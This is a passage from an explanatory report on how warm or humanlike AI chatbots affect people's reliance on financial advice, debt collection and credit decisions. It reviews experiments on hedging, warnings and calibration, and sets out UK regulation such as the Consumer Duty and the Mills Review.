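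Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. How warm the bot seemed therefore depended on who customers thought was speaking as well as on what it said. This is evidence of aversion to machines rather than overreliance on them. The undisclosed bot's success isn't evidence of overreliance on AI either, because those customers had no reason to think they were talking to a bot.

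Luo and colleagues report sales, which don't show whether disclosure protected customers from unsuitable loan renewals or led them to turn down good ones.

Luo's result seems to conflict with Merkle's finding that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a professional's. But Merkle's participants received advice on an investment decision they were making, while Luo's customers got a sales call. Familiarity with AI may matter too. Disclosure reduced sales less among customers who had used AI before, so its effect might be smaller today than it was in 2019.

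### Do explanations help people spot a wrong refusal?

A lender's chatbot may also have to explain why an application failed. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people notice mistakes in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the FCA. They asked 8,860 British adults to judge five invented credit decisions as if they were the applicant, warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors, and paid them for correct answers.

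Two of the decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, it used only debt collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and averages for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used the data. A second showed only the factors the algorithm had considered and how much each one mattered. A third combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives results for the simplest explanation and the change in percentage points with each of the others.

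| | Data list | Key factors | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Correct across all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made people more confident but, on average, less accurate. Explanations helped slightly with false data, which people could check against the applicant's profile, but hurt when people had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the reasoning was sound.

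With the data list, people accepted about 95% of the right decisions and 27% of the wrong ones, a gap of 68 points. With the decision rule, they accepted the same share of right decisions but 39% of wrong ones, a gap of 56 points. The decision rule therefore left people worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones rather than more compliant in general, although their acceptance of right decisions could hardly have risen further.

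Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so it doesn't show that explanations are worse than none. The researchers also defined a wrong decision as one that disagreed with their own simplified model of who would miss a payment, and real lenders consider other things. Participants read tables rather than talking to a chatbot, so the experiment didn't test whether a patient, friendly conversation about a refusal has the same effect. If it does, an applicant could feel well informed and not use any right she has to ask for a human review.

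### Human and AI debt collectors

Choi and colleagues studied calls to people who had fallen behind on loans from a large Chinese online lender, which mostly charged the legal maximum of 24% a year. The lender's AI caller followed a script in a voice that people could easily recognise as a machine's. It stated the debt, usually asked for payment within two hours, and warned of consequences such as a damaged credit record. If borrowers said they had no money, it might tell them to borrow from family or friends. Human callers also had templates, but could depart from them.

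The researchers measured the money collected as a share of the amount overdue, and gave less weight to late payments. If *D* is the amount overdue and *C*ₜ is the amount collected on day *t*, the measure is

(1/*D*) × Σ *C*ₜ/1.00066ᵗ⁻².

Calls began on day 2. The daily rate of 0.066% equals 24% a year, so 100 yuan collected a year late counts as about 79 yuan.

The lender left nearly all debts with principal of 300 yuan ($42) or less to the AI permanently, and passed larger ones to people by day 6. Choi and colleagues therefore compared borrowers just below and just above that limit. They also analysed a randomised experiment on larger debts. The AI called half of the borrowers on days 2 to 5 before people took over, while people made all the calls to the other half. The table shows how much less the lender collected from the borrowers assigned to AI, in percentage points of the overdue amount.

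| Time since the due date | AI throughout, small debts | AI for four days, then people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Day 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| One year | 5 | 0.7 |

The day 2 gap for small debts is probably lower because about 80% of borrowers just above the cutoff were also called by the AI at first. In the randomised experiment, the gap reached 12 points on day 5, then narrowed quickly but never closed. Borrowers the AI called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

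Something about the AI may have permanently put people off the lender. When a less effective human, such as a new employee or a weekend caller, made the first call, the shortfall disappeared or nearly did so over time. But even those callers collected far more than the AI did, and Choi and colleagues accept that an equally ineffective human might have done the same lasting damage.

The AI did worse partly because it got fewer borrowers to promise to pay. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to make a promise to the AI than to a person. This gap is exaggerated because human callers counted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay the same day. Borrowers who promised a person were also 20 percentage points more likely to pay that same day than those who promised the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that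 people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine.

Human callers also phoned 29% more often than the AI, and their first answered calls averaged 47 seconds, compared with 28 for the AI. The longer intervals between the AI's calls seem to account for only 1.7 points of the 9-point gap on day 2. The rest could come from the voice, the rigid script or the AI's limited ability to handle unexpected answers. To isolate the effect of humanlikeness, researchers would need to have a person and a machine deliver the same script, or give the same AI two voices. The study also provides little evidence about today's language models, which can converse much more flexibly.

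Involving AI doesn't always reduce repayment. Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, reproduces the abstract of a Dutch field experiment by Zhou and Wang in which an algorithm decided which borrowers to call. The algorithm's choices led to more repayment with fewer calls than human officers' choices did. People still made the calls, so borrowers were not responding to a machine.

The amount collected can't measure overreliance or underreliance on the AI. A lender counts it as a failure when a borrower ignores the AI, but whether ignoring it hurts the borrower depends on what else she needs the money for. Paying quickly avoids late fees and a bad credit record, yet someone who pays a collector with her rent money may be worse off.

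### Less shame and less pressure

If people feel less obliged to a machine, they may also feel less ashamed in front of it. In *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), 3,514 people, nearly all in Europe, read the script of a phone call in which a debtor agreed to pay an overdue bill in instalments. The debtor spoke to a human assistant in one version and an AI in the other. The researchers estimate a 19% chance of feeling stigmatised with the human and an 11% chance with the AI, and the difference grew with age.

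On a five-point scale, participants rated the human as slightly more empathetic than the AI (4.08 against 3.97) and the process with the human as slightly fairer (4.33 against 4.24). They trusted the information from both equally (4.23).

The label may not fully explain the effects on stigma and empathy, because the human version also described a longer wait and had more pauses. Participants did not need any experience of debt collection, and none had a real bill to pay. PAIR Finance's *Europe-wide study* (2026) says that AI reduces "emotional stress" by 36%, but the published outcome was stigma, which fell by an estimated 8 percentage points. PAIR Finance, a debt collection company, commissioned the study and employs two of its three authors.

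Choi's and Goetze's results may have the same cause. A caller who seems unable to judge people puts less moral pressure on them, so they may break a promise more easily but also find it easier to admit that they can't pay. This fits the earlier finding that embarrassed people are more willing to turn to AI. A lender that wants customers to report hardship early could benefit from having a machine make the call, even if the lender collects less in the first week.

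### Would a kinder chatbot help?

Few experiments show how people in debt respond to a kind chatbot. *EmoDebt* (2025) notes that few studies have examined the emotional strategies of language models in debt negotiations, and its own negotiations were between AI agents. In *Everyone is unique* (2026), human annotators scored AI-generated debt collection dialogues partly on whether the collector acknowledged and validated the debtor's feelings. This rating measures how empathetic the collector seems to an observer, but it doesn't show what a real borrower would agree to.

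Evidence about human collectors suggests that warmth could affect repayment. Choi and colleagues cite research by Laudenbach and Siegel in which bank agents with more likeable voices were especially effective at getting late borrowers to pay. They also cite a study by Karlan and colleagues in which text messages improved repayment only when the messages included the name of the bank manager who had previously served the client. A chatbot hasn't previously served the borrower, so giving it a name may not have the same effect.

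*EmoDebt* also describes research by Liao and colleagues on recorded collection calls, which found that borrowers repaid sooner when collectors evoked happiness or fear and later when collectors provoked anger. A lender could therefore profit from both reassurance and threats, so a collector's kindness doesn't show that its proposal is in the borrower's interest. The industry already promotes empathy as a way to collect more. A sponsor's statement in Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *Modernizing Debt Collection through AI and Emotional Intelligence* says that combining AI with emotionally intelligent staff helps increase collection rates.

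Language models may also be too generous for the lender. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to concede more than human negotiators. This helps the borrower if the lender honours the deal, but if the lender later rejects it, a borrower who relied on it may already have spent the money she expected to keep.

None of these experiments measured whether borrowers agreed to payments they couldn't afford, which would be the clearest harm from a warm collector. A borrower who feels understood might accept £100 a month when she can spare only £60.

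### Complaints about bank chatbots

*Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, draws on customer complaints. It estimates that 98 million people, or 37% of the US population, used a financial institution's chatbot in 2022 (cited in Katten's *Is Your AI Intelligent Enough?*). It concludes that chatbots can answer basic questions but that "their effectiveness wanes as problems become more complex" (quoted in Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots*, 2023).

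The complaints were largely about failing to get help. Katten describes the CFPB's concern about "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps giving customers unhelpful replies without letting them reach a person. The CFPB also wanted chatbots to recognise when customers are exercising a legal right. If a borrower disputes a charge in the chat and the software treats it as a general question, she may wrongly believe she has started a formal dispute. She would then be relying too much on the chatbot's ability to act, even if everything it told her was true.

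The CFPB noted that some of these chatbots have human names. A name like Erica or Amy might lead customers to think the chatbot understands more than it does, but complaints can't establish this. They also can't show how common the failures are, because satisfied customers rarely write to a regulator.

### What did the FTC accuse Cleo of?

Cleo is an American cash-advance app known for its joking chat persona, so it may seem to be a real case of a friendly AI misleading borrowers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued the company in March 2025. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) makes three accusations:

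- Cleo misrepresented how much money customers would receive and how quickly.
- It did not clearly disclose important terms before taking their billing details.
- It did not give them a simple way to stop recurring charges.

None of these concerns the app's persona or tone.

Cleo advertised advances of up to $250 on its $5.99-a-month Plus plan. A less redacted version of the FTC complaint, filed in May, alleges that only 0.3% of Plus customers who received an advance got that much, and that most got less than $45. Getting the money "today" cost another $3.99 to $9.99, and it still might not arrive until the next day. Someone who borrowed $45 with one month of Plus and the cheapest express transfer would pay $9.98 in fees, or 22% of the advance.

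The AI involved was an automated scoring system, not a friendly advisor. It decided whether to offer an advance and how much. According to the complaint, Cleo withheld the amount until customers had subscribed, and until at least late 2023 it kept people with an unpaid advance from cancelling, so they had to keep paying the monthly fee.

The part of the complaint most relevant to the chat is an internal message from March 2021. An employee reported that Cleo's "auto-replies" still promised same-day payment for a $3.99 fee, and asked whether this was wrong, since payment took 24 hours. The alleged problem was the promise itself, which would have been just as misleading in a plain voice.

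Cleo agreed to pay $17 million to settle the case, according to the FTC, which has since returned more than $15.8 million to consumers. The FTC brought a similar case against FloatMe, another cash-advance app. It alleged that FloatMe promised members up to $50 instantly, but that new members could get only $20 and had to pay $4 for instant access.

Advice to be more sceptical would have been of limited use to Cleo's customers because they could not find out how much they would receive until they had paid to subscribe. An investor who doubts a chatbot can look up a fund's fees.

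## Which safeguards bring reliance into line with accuracy?

Investors gain little from doubting every recommendation equally, even when they can look up a fund's fees. A good safeguard reduces how often people follow wrong advice without reducing how often they follow correct advice. Most experiments on safeguards used medical questions, logic puzzles or trivia, and few involved a warm chatbot. These experiments can suggest safeguards to try in finance, but the effects there may be larger or smaller.

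### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot that expresses uncertainty gives people a reason to check its answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and all but one group also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal wording ("It's unclear, but...").

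Without hedges, people agreed with 88.5% of the AI's right answers and 67.0% of its wrong ones. With first-person hedges, the figures were 90.2% and 52.2%. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect (88.7% and 59.9%). First-person hedges therefore reduced agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones, as a safeguard should, although this part of the analysis was exploratory. Even with these hedges, people did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without AI, who chose the wrong answer only 35.3% of the time.

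The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. An internet search can settle a medical fact or a fund's fee, but people can't easily use one to decide how much of a pension to hold in shares.

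Later evidence on hedging is less favourable. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A firm whose AI hedges may also lose customers. In the medical experiment, willingness to use the AI fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it hedged in the first person.

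### Warnings and other changes to the answer

A general disclaimer is easier to add, because the same sentence goes under every answer. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) showed 186 medical students feedback that disagreed with their diagnoses. The students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with a warning and 15.3% without one. They ignored most of the advice even without a warning, so the warning could not have reduced reliance much. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped anyone reject wrong advice.

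In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments from several fields and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. People may learn nothing new from such a warning, since most young investors in the FCA's survey already knew that AI could be inaccurate.

Bo, Wan and Anderson found a partial exception in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 people two hard logic puzzles and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group's advice came with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Another group saw the model's least certain words in red or pink. A third group got only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer themselves.

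The table shows how often participants followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, "right" means closer to the truth than the participant's own estimate, and any move towards the advice counts as following it.

| | Puzzles, right advice | Puzzles, wrong advice | Jars, right advice | Jars, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
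| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the puzzles, the disclaimer widened the gap between how much people followed right and wrong advice from 10 points to 27. This was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons of how selectively people followed advice (p = .04), and one such result in 12 could easily be chance. Leaving out the answer mostly made people follow both right and wrong advice less. On the jars, they followed wrong advice 28 points less and right advice 24 points less.

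Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the chatbot's accuracy. With the earlier stakes, where right advice gains £100 and wrong advice loses £300, highlighting would help only if the chatbot were right less than about 79% of the time, assuming it changed behaviour as it did on the puzzles. At 70% accuracy, highlighting would turn an average loss of £4.20 per piece of advice into a gain of £2.20. At 90%, it would reduce the average gain from £42.60 to £35.40. The drop in following right advice could be due to chance (p = .1), but a bank with an accurate assistant should check for it.

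Participants also found the advice less helpful with any of the safeguards, and highlighting made it seem less accurate too. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop noticing a warning they see all the time. They suggest saving warnings for situations where errors are especially likely.

A more specific warning might say that the assistant often makes mistakes about pension tax. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. People's own hunches are a poor substitute for this information. In the general-knowledge experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. To write a useful warning, a firm would have to measure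 its assistant's error rate on each subject.

### Calibrated models and calibrated users

A chatbot could instead attach a confidence figure to each answer. A model is calibrated if these figures match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident.

To be useful, confidence figures must be calibrated and must also vary with each answer's chance of being right. A model that is right 75% of the time and attaches "75%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its figures can't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

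Suppose a calibrated chatbot gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 100 with 60%, so 150 are right and 50 are wrong. If each right answer gains the user £100 and each wrong one loses £300, a user who follows all of them gains £15,000 and loses £15,000. One who follows only the 90% answers gains £9,000 and loses £3,000. Both use the same chatbot, but only the second user matches their reliance to its confidence.

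People may also misinterpret a correct figure. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use a model's predictions of repayment or rain to decide whether to approve loans or cancel outdoor plans. Calibrating the loan model cut the average gap between its stated probabilities and actual repayment rates from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6, but calibration alone didn't bring people's decisions into line with the predictions.

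The researchers' explanation comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people make decisions under risk. It holds that people treat a stated probability *p* as if it were

*w*(*p*) = *p*ᵞ/[*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ]¹ᐟᵞ,

where γ measures the distortion. With the researchers' value of 0.71, a stated 80% feels like 68%. At the stakes above, the break-even accuracy is 75%, so a user who feels this way would reject advice that is worth £20 on average.

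Nizri and colleagues adjusted the displayed probabilities to offset how people distort them, and people's decisions then followed the predictions more closely. But under the formula, an 80% chance would have to be shown as about 91% to feel like 80%. Anyone who took the 91% literally would rely on the model too much, and a financial firm would have trouble defending a figure it knew was inflated.

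Knowing an AI's overall accuracy doesn't ensure that people rely on it the right amount either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but answered only 49.8% of the questions correctly with its help. If the AI performed as described, they would have done much better by always agreeing with it. Explanations then made them more confident but no more accurate.

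People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a display of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue. When the AI was overconfident, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 rounds and 19% in the last ten. Even when its confidence was not skewed, participants at first accepted 48% of its wrong answers.

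Those participants found out after every round whether they had been right. A pension saver may wait decades to find out, and even then can't tell whether a poor result came from the advice or from chance. Learning was also much harder when the AI's less confident answers were more often right, and 44% of participants in that group failed to learn this pattern. Real chatbots may show a similar pattern. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used words that expressed certainty.

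Steyvers and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's wording matched its internal confidence. Users then need a sensible option when confidence is low, which for a financial chatbot might mean leaving the money where it is for now or referring the question to an adviser.

### Making people stop and check

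A firm can also slow the decision down, for example by asking customers to state their own choice first, open the fee table or wait a day before confirming. The aim is to get people to think about the advice instead of accepting it automatically. Buçinca and colleagues concluded from a nutrition experiment, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, that such steps can reduce overreliance.

Everyone in the experiment with puzzles and jars had to answer alone first, which Bo and colleagues regard as a safeguard in itself, but participants still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the puzzles. Leaving the final answer out of the advice added effort, and participants spent nearly twice as long on the advice about the jars, relative to their first attempt. The disclaimer added hardly any time and worked at least as well, so more effort doesn't guarantee better judgement.

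The weakness of optional checks is that the people who most need them may not use them. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside the chatbot on every question, and the participants who trusted chatbots most were the least likely to visit other websites. An optional link to a fee table might likewise attract mainly customers who were already careful. Requiring customers to open the table would reach everyone, but some would click through it unread or give up on a good investment.

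Reliance also depends on what the customer sees when checking an answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a second experiment by Kim's team in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Explanations of credit refusals had a similar weakness. An explanation may only make an answer seem complete, without making it easier to check as a source does.

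### A second opinion

Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another. If each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as one chatbot's answer.

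The results from Yazan and colleagues look more like the second case. When the chatbot was right, people who consulted more AI sources were more likely to answer correctly (p = .019). When it was wrong, consulting more AI sources made no significant difference (p = .329). The second opinion seems to have reduced underreliance without protecting people from the chatbot's errors. The researchers deliberately chose trivia that confused chatbots, which makes shared mistakes more likely, but financial chatbots can also share tendencies, as the identical withdrawal advice in the Georgia study showed.

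A human second opinion isn't always a safeguard either. In the savings bank experiment, involving a banker made customers more likely to follow the advice but didn't make the advice more accurate. To be useful, the second adviser should review the client's circumstances before seeing the chatbot's answer, and should have no stake in the sale.

One possible safeguard is to certify the system as a whole. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reports an online study in which participants decided how much of €10,000 to entrust to an adviser. Certifying the robo-advisor, or mathematically proving that it respected investors' preferences, had almost no effect on trust or investment. Learning whether the adviser had succeeded or failed changed trust much more. This is worrying because one good result may be luck.

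### Should the chatbot drop its friendly tone before a decision?

A bank could let its assistant chat warmly about budgeting but switch to a plain tone when it recommends a product. This would address the effect of warmth directly, without making customers do extra work. The approach is untested, because the chatbots in the experiments on tone kept the same manner throughout.

The evidence is mixed on whether a neutral tone would help. If people followed 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice from a neutral chatbot, estimates from the general-knowledge experiment imply that they would follow about 82% and 58% from a warm one. Switching to a neutral tone would then prevent many mistakes, but people would also reject some good advice. The flood-barrier experiment suggests that a plain voice could also make a sales pitch more persuasive.

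Politeness may even help. A 2025 quiz study by Pak and colleagues, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, is titled "Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations". Kim and colleagues also found their largest improvement with "I'm not sure", the more personal of the two hedges, although its advantage over the impersonal one could be chance. A bank that makes its assistant sound less human might therefore weaken the assistant's warnings, but Kim and colleagues caution that the first person might also make unjustified confidence more persuasive.

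### How could a firm test a persona before release?

Since the same safeguard can help in one task and fail in another, a firm needs to test its own assistant on its own kind of decision. It could randomly give participants a warm or a plain version and, separately, right or wrong advice. The dominated fund that Greubel and colleagues used would make it clear which advice was wrong. If *W* is the share of people who follow wrong advice and *R* the share who follow right advice, the main result would be

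(*W*warm − *W*plain) − (*R*warm − *R*plain).

A positive figure means that warmth has made customers worse at telling right advice from wrong. Zero means that warmth has changed the shares of right and wrong advice they follow by the same amount, so its effect on them depends on the assistant's accuracy.

If each person made one decision, the firm would need to test about 1,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 points, and more than 11,000 for a difference of 5 points. Most experiments on tone have had far fewer participants, but a bank with millions of customers could run a test that size.

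This first test should keep the facts and length of the advice the same to isolate the effect of tone. In a second test, each version should write its own advice, because a warm persona may also change what the model recommends. Participants should also describe their own needs. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* found that personalised advice improved decisions only when the advisor had understood the investor's preferences, and otherwise steered people towards the wrong assets.

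Testing the model alone would miss these problems. In a medical study by Bean and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, language models on their own identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but members of the public using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

Stakes are harder to reproduce. The University of Bayreuth (2026) describes the dominated-fund experiment as fully incentivised, but participants could lose only pennies. A firm could offer larger payments, or give a few randomly chosen participants the full value of their portfolios. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), American participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds and could then ask to consult a professional about applying the same strategy to their own money, which measured commitment without risking their savings.

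The firm should record what people do before they make a choice, what they choose and how much money they lose as a result. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether users doubt an answer, try to check it, succeed in checking it and still rely on it. Questionnaires alone are not enough for this. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%.

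For decisions about amounts, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a pension portfolio experiment, distinguishes whether people change their plan, whether they move towards the advice, and how far they move. If people move a quarter of the way towards the advice on average, everyone may have moved a little, or a quarter of them may have adopted it completely and would bear the full cost of a mistake.

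If the assistant states its confidence, the test should vary how closely that confidence matches its accuracy. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes how to simulate two assistants for this purpose. The calibrated one displays a confidence *c* between 50% and 95% and is right with that probability. The overconfident one also displays *c*, but its real chance of being right lies between 50% and *c* and averages (0.5 + 2*c*)/3. When it displays 80%, it is right about 70% of the time. If a persona leads people to follow both assistants equally, it has made them stop paying attention to accuracy.

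One session can't reveal fatigue, so some participants should use the assistant for several weeks. The firm should also repeat the test after changing the underlying model. After each test, it should tell participants which advice was wrong.

Finally, it should report results by financial knowledge and signs of vulnerability, such as problem debt or a recent bereavement. Reani and colleagues found signs that novices and knowledgeable investors respond differently to a humanlike advisor, and an average can hide this difference. If a persona has no effect on 80% of customers but makes the other 20% follow wrong advice 20 points more often, the average rise is only 4 points. To detect the 20-point rise, the firm would have to recruit extra people from the group at risk.

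## When do the rules on financial advice apply to a chatbot?

A British bank has a legal reason to test whether its assistant leads customers into bad decisions, but the company behind a general chatbot that answers the same questions may have no duty to do so under financial law. The difference comes from the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need a financial licence from those that don't.

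A woman who asks whether to move her pension into a particular fund could get an equally friendly yes from a licensed robo-advisor, her bank's assistant or a general chatbot, but her legal protection depends on which one she asked.

### One pension question, three systems

In Britain, whether a business needs a licence depends on what it does, whatever technology it uses. According to the FCA's Mills Review, a business needs one if it carries out a specified activity involving a specified product "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury defines what requires a licence, and the FCA can recommend changes.

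Regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without making a personal recommendation. For example, "This fund charges 0.2% a year" is guidance, while "You retire in 15 years, so you should move your pension into this fund" is advice.

| | Licensed robo-advisor | Bank's assistant | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
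| **Status of the answer** | Regulated advice | Usually guidance or targeted support | Outside the perimeter, in the FCA's view |
| **Main duty** | Recommend only what suits her, and deliver good outcomes | Deliver good outcomes | General consumer law |
| **Who owes it** | The advice firm | The bank | The chatbot's provider |
| **Where she can complain** | The firm, then the Financial Ombudsman Service | The bank, then the Financial Ombudsman Service | The provider, then the courts |

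The robo-advisor's owner must find out enough about the customer, including her finances, her aims and how much she could afford to lose, to judge whether the fund suits her. The ombudsman can order a licensed firm to compensate her for unsuitable advice. If the firm has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. Neither covers losses on a suitable investment.

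A bank's assistant is harder to classify because the bank can choose what kind of help it provides. The bank can give only guidance, or it can get permission to give full advice. Since April 2026 it has also been able to offer targeted support, in which a licensed firm makes a recommendation designed for a group of people with something in common. For example, a bank could recommend a diversified fund to customers in their thirties whose pensions are entirely in cash, but it could not present this as advice based on a full assessment of one customer's needs.

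A bank that makes its assistant sound as if it knows each customer risks turning guidance into regulated advice. A recommendation can count as personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the individual, even if the firm knows little about her. Saying "From everything you've told me, this fund feels right for you" might do that, but a cheerful greeting doesn't.

EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that general chatbots fall outside the FCA's remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. This distinction is hard to apply to general chatbots with finance features. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer features that read users' financial accounts, and an answer based on someone's balances looks much more like a personal recommendation than a general explanation of pensions does.

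In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's conclusion, arguing that it "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". One complication is the business test. A chatbot's provider clearly runs a business, but it is less clear that the business is advising people on pensions. The Mills Review leaves open both this question and how the advice boundary works in a conversation.

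If the general chatbot's answer was bad, the customer can't go to the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, though many users believe they can. Consumer law might still help her, but the Mills Review cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that the law's effectiveness for harm caused by AI can depend on the context. She would also have to bring the claim herself.

She may not be able to act on the chatbot's "yes" alone. If her pension guarantees an income and is worth more than £30,000, British law requires her to take advice from a licensed adviser before giving up the guarantee.

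### What the Consumer Duty adds

The Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, applies to a bank's assistant even when the assistant gives no regulated advice. The duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their products must meet customers' needs and provide fair value. Their communications must help people make "effective, timely and properly informed decisions", and their support must let customers get the benefit of what they bought.

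None of these tests forbids a friendly voice, but a bank needs to know how that voice affects customers' choices. If its assistant steered customers into a dominated fund, as the chatbots built by Greubel and colleagues did, the bank would struggle to call that a good outcome, even if customers enjoyed the chat.

Satisfaction scores are also poor evidence of understanding. In the FCA's experiment on credit refusals, some explanations made people more confident about challenging wrong decisions but worse at spotting them. A better test would be to ask customers which of two funds would cost them more over ten years, then compare the answers of those who had used a warm assistant with the answers of those who had used a plain one.

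Firms must also consider vulnerable customers, whom the FCA defines as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Poor health, a bereavement, debt or low confidence with money can all make someone vulnerable. An assistant that produces good results on average therefore still falls short if it misleads people in one of these groups. In *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the law firm TLT similarly warns firms not to assume that a single AI-first approach for everyone will satisfy the duty.

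A bank can't pass these responsibilities to the company that built its model, because the FCA holds firms responsible for AI they buy from others. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive must also take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their area.

A customer can't sue a firm just for breaching the duty, although the ombudsman can take a breach into account. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on the FCA and on customers who realise something went wrong. Someone who trusts a friendly assistant and never compares its fund with a cheaper one will see no reason to complain.

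### The Mills Review and the FCA's reply

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to review how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. He received 140 written submissions and published his review in July 2026. His recommendations don't bind the board.

Mills describes five stages of growing AI autonomy. A person uses AI as a tool, works with it, receives its recommendations, approves actions it has prepared, or just monitors it. He concludes that existing rules work well for the first three stages, but his chart of regulatory strain shows pressure on the regulatory perimeter at the third, where "AI recommends, human decides". Chatbot advisors are already at that stage. The Consumer Duty still works there for licensed firms, but it doesn't apply to providers outside the perimeter.

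Mills's first recommendation is that the FCA review how people use general chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could follow. The FCA would then decide whether to change its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills wants the review finished within three to six months of his report, which means by early January 2027.

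For the longer term, he suggests giving the FCA stronger powers, including under the Designated Activities Regime. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that this regime can bring a particular activity under FCA rules even if the provider isn't otherwise regulated. The government could therefore set rules for recommending pension funds without requiring a chatbot's provider to become a licensed financial firm.

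The FCA replied in October. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, set out its position in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the regulator was including six of the seven recommendations in its current work. Rusu also asked chatbot providers, without setting a deadline, to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their financial information and advice.

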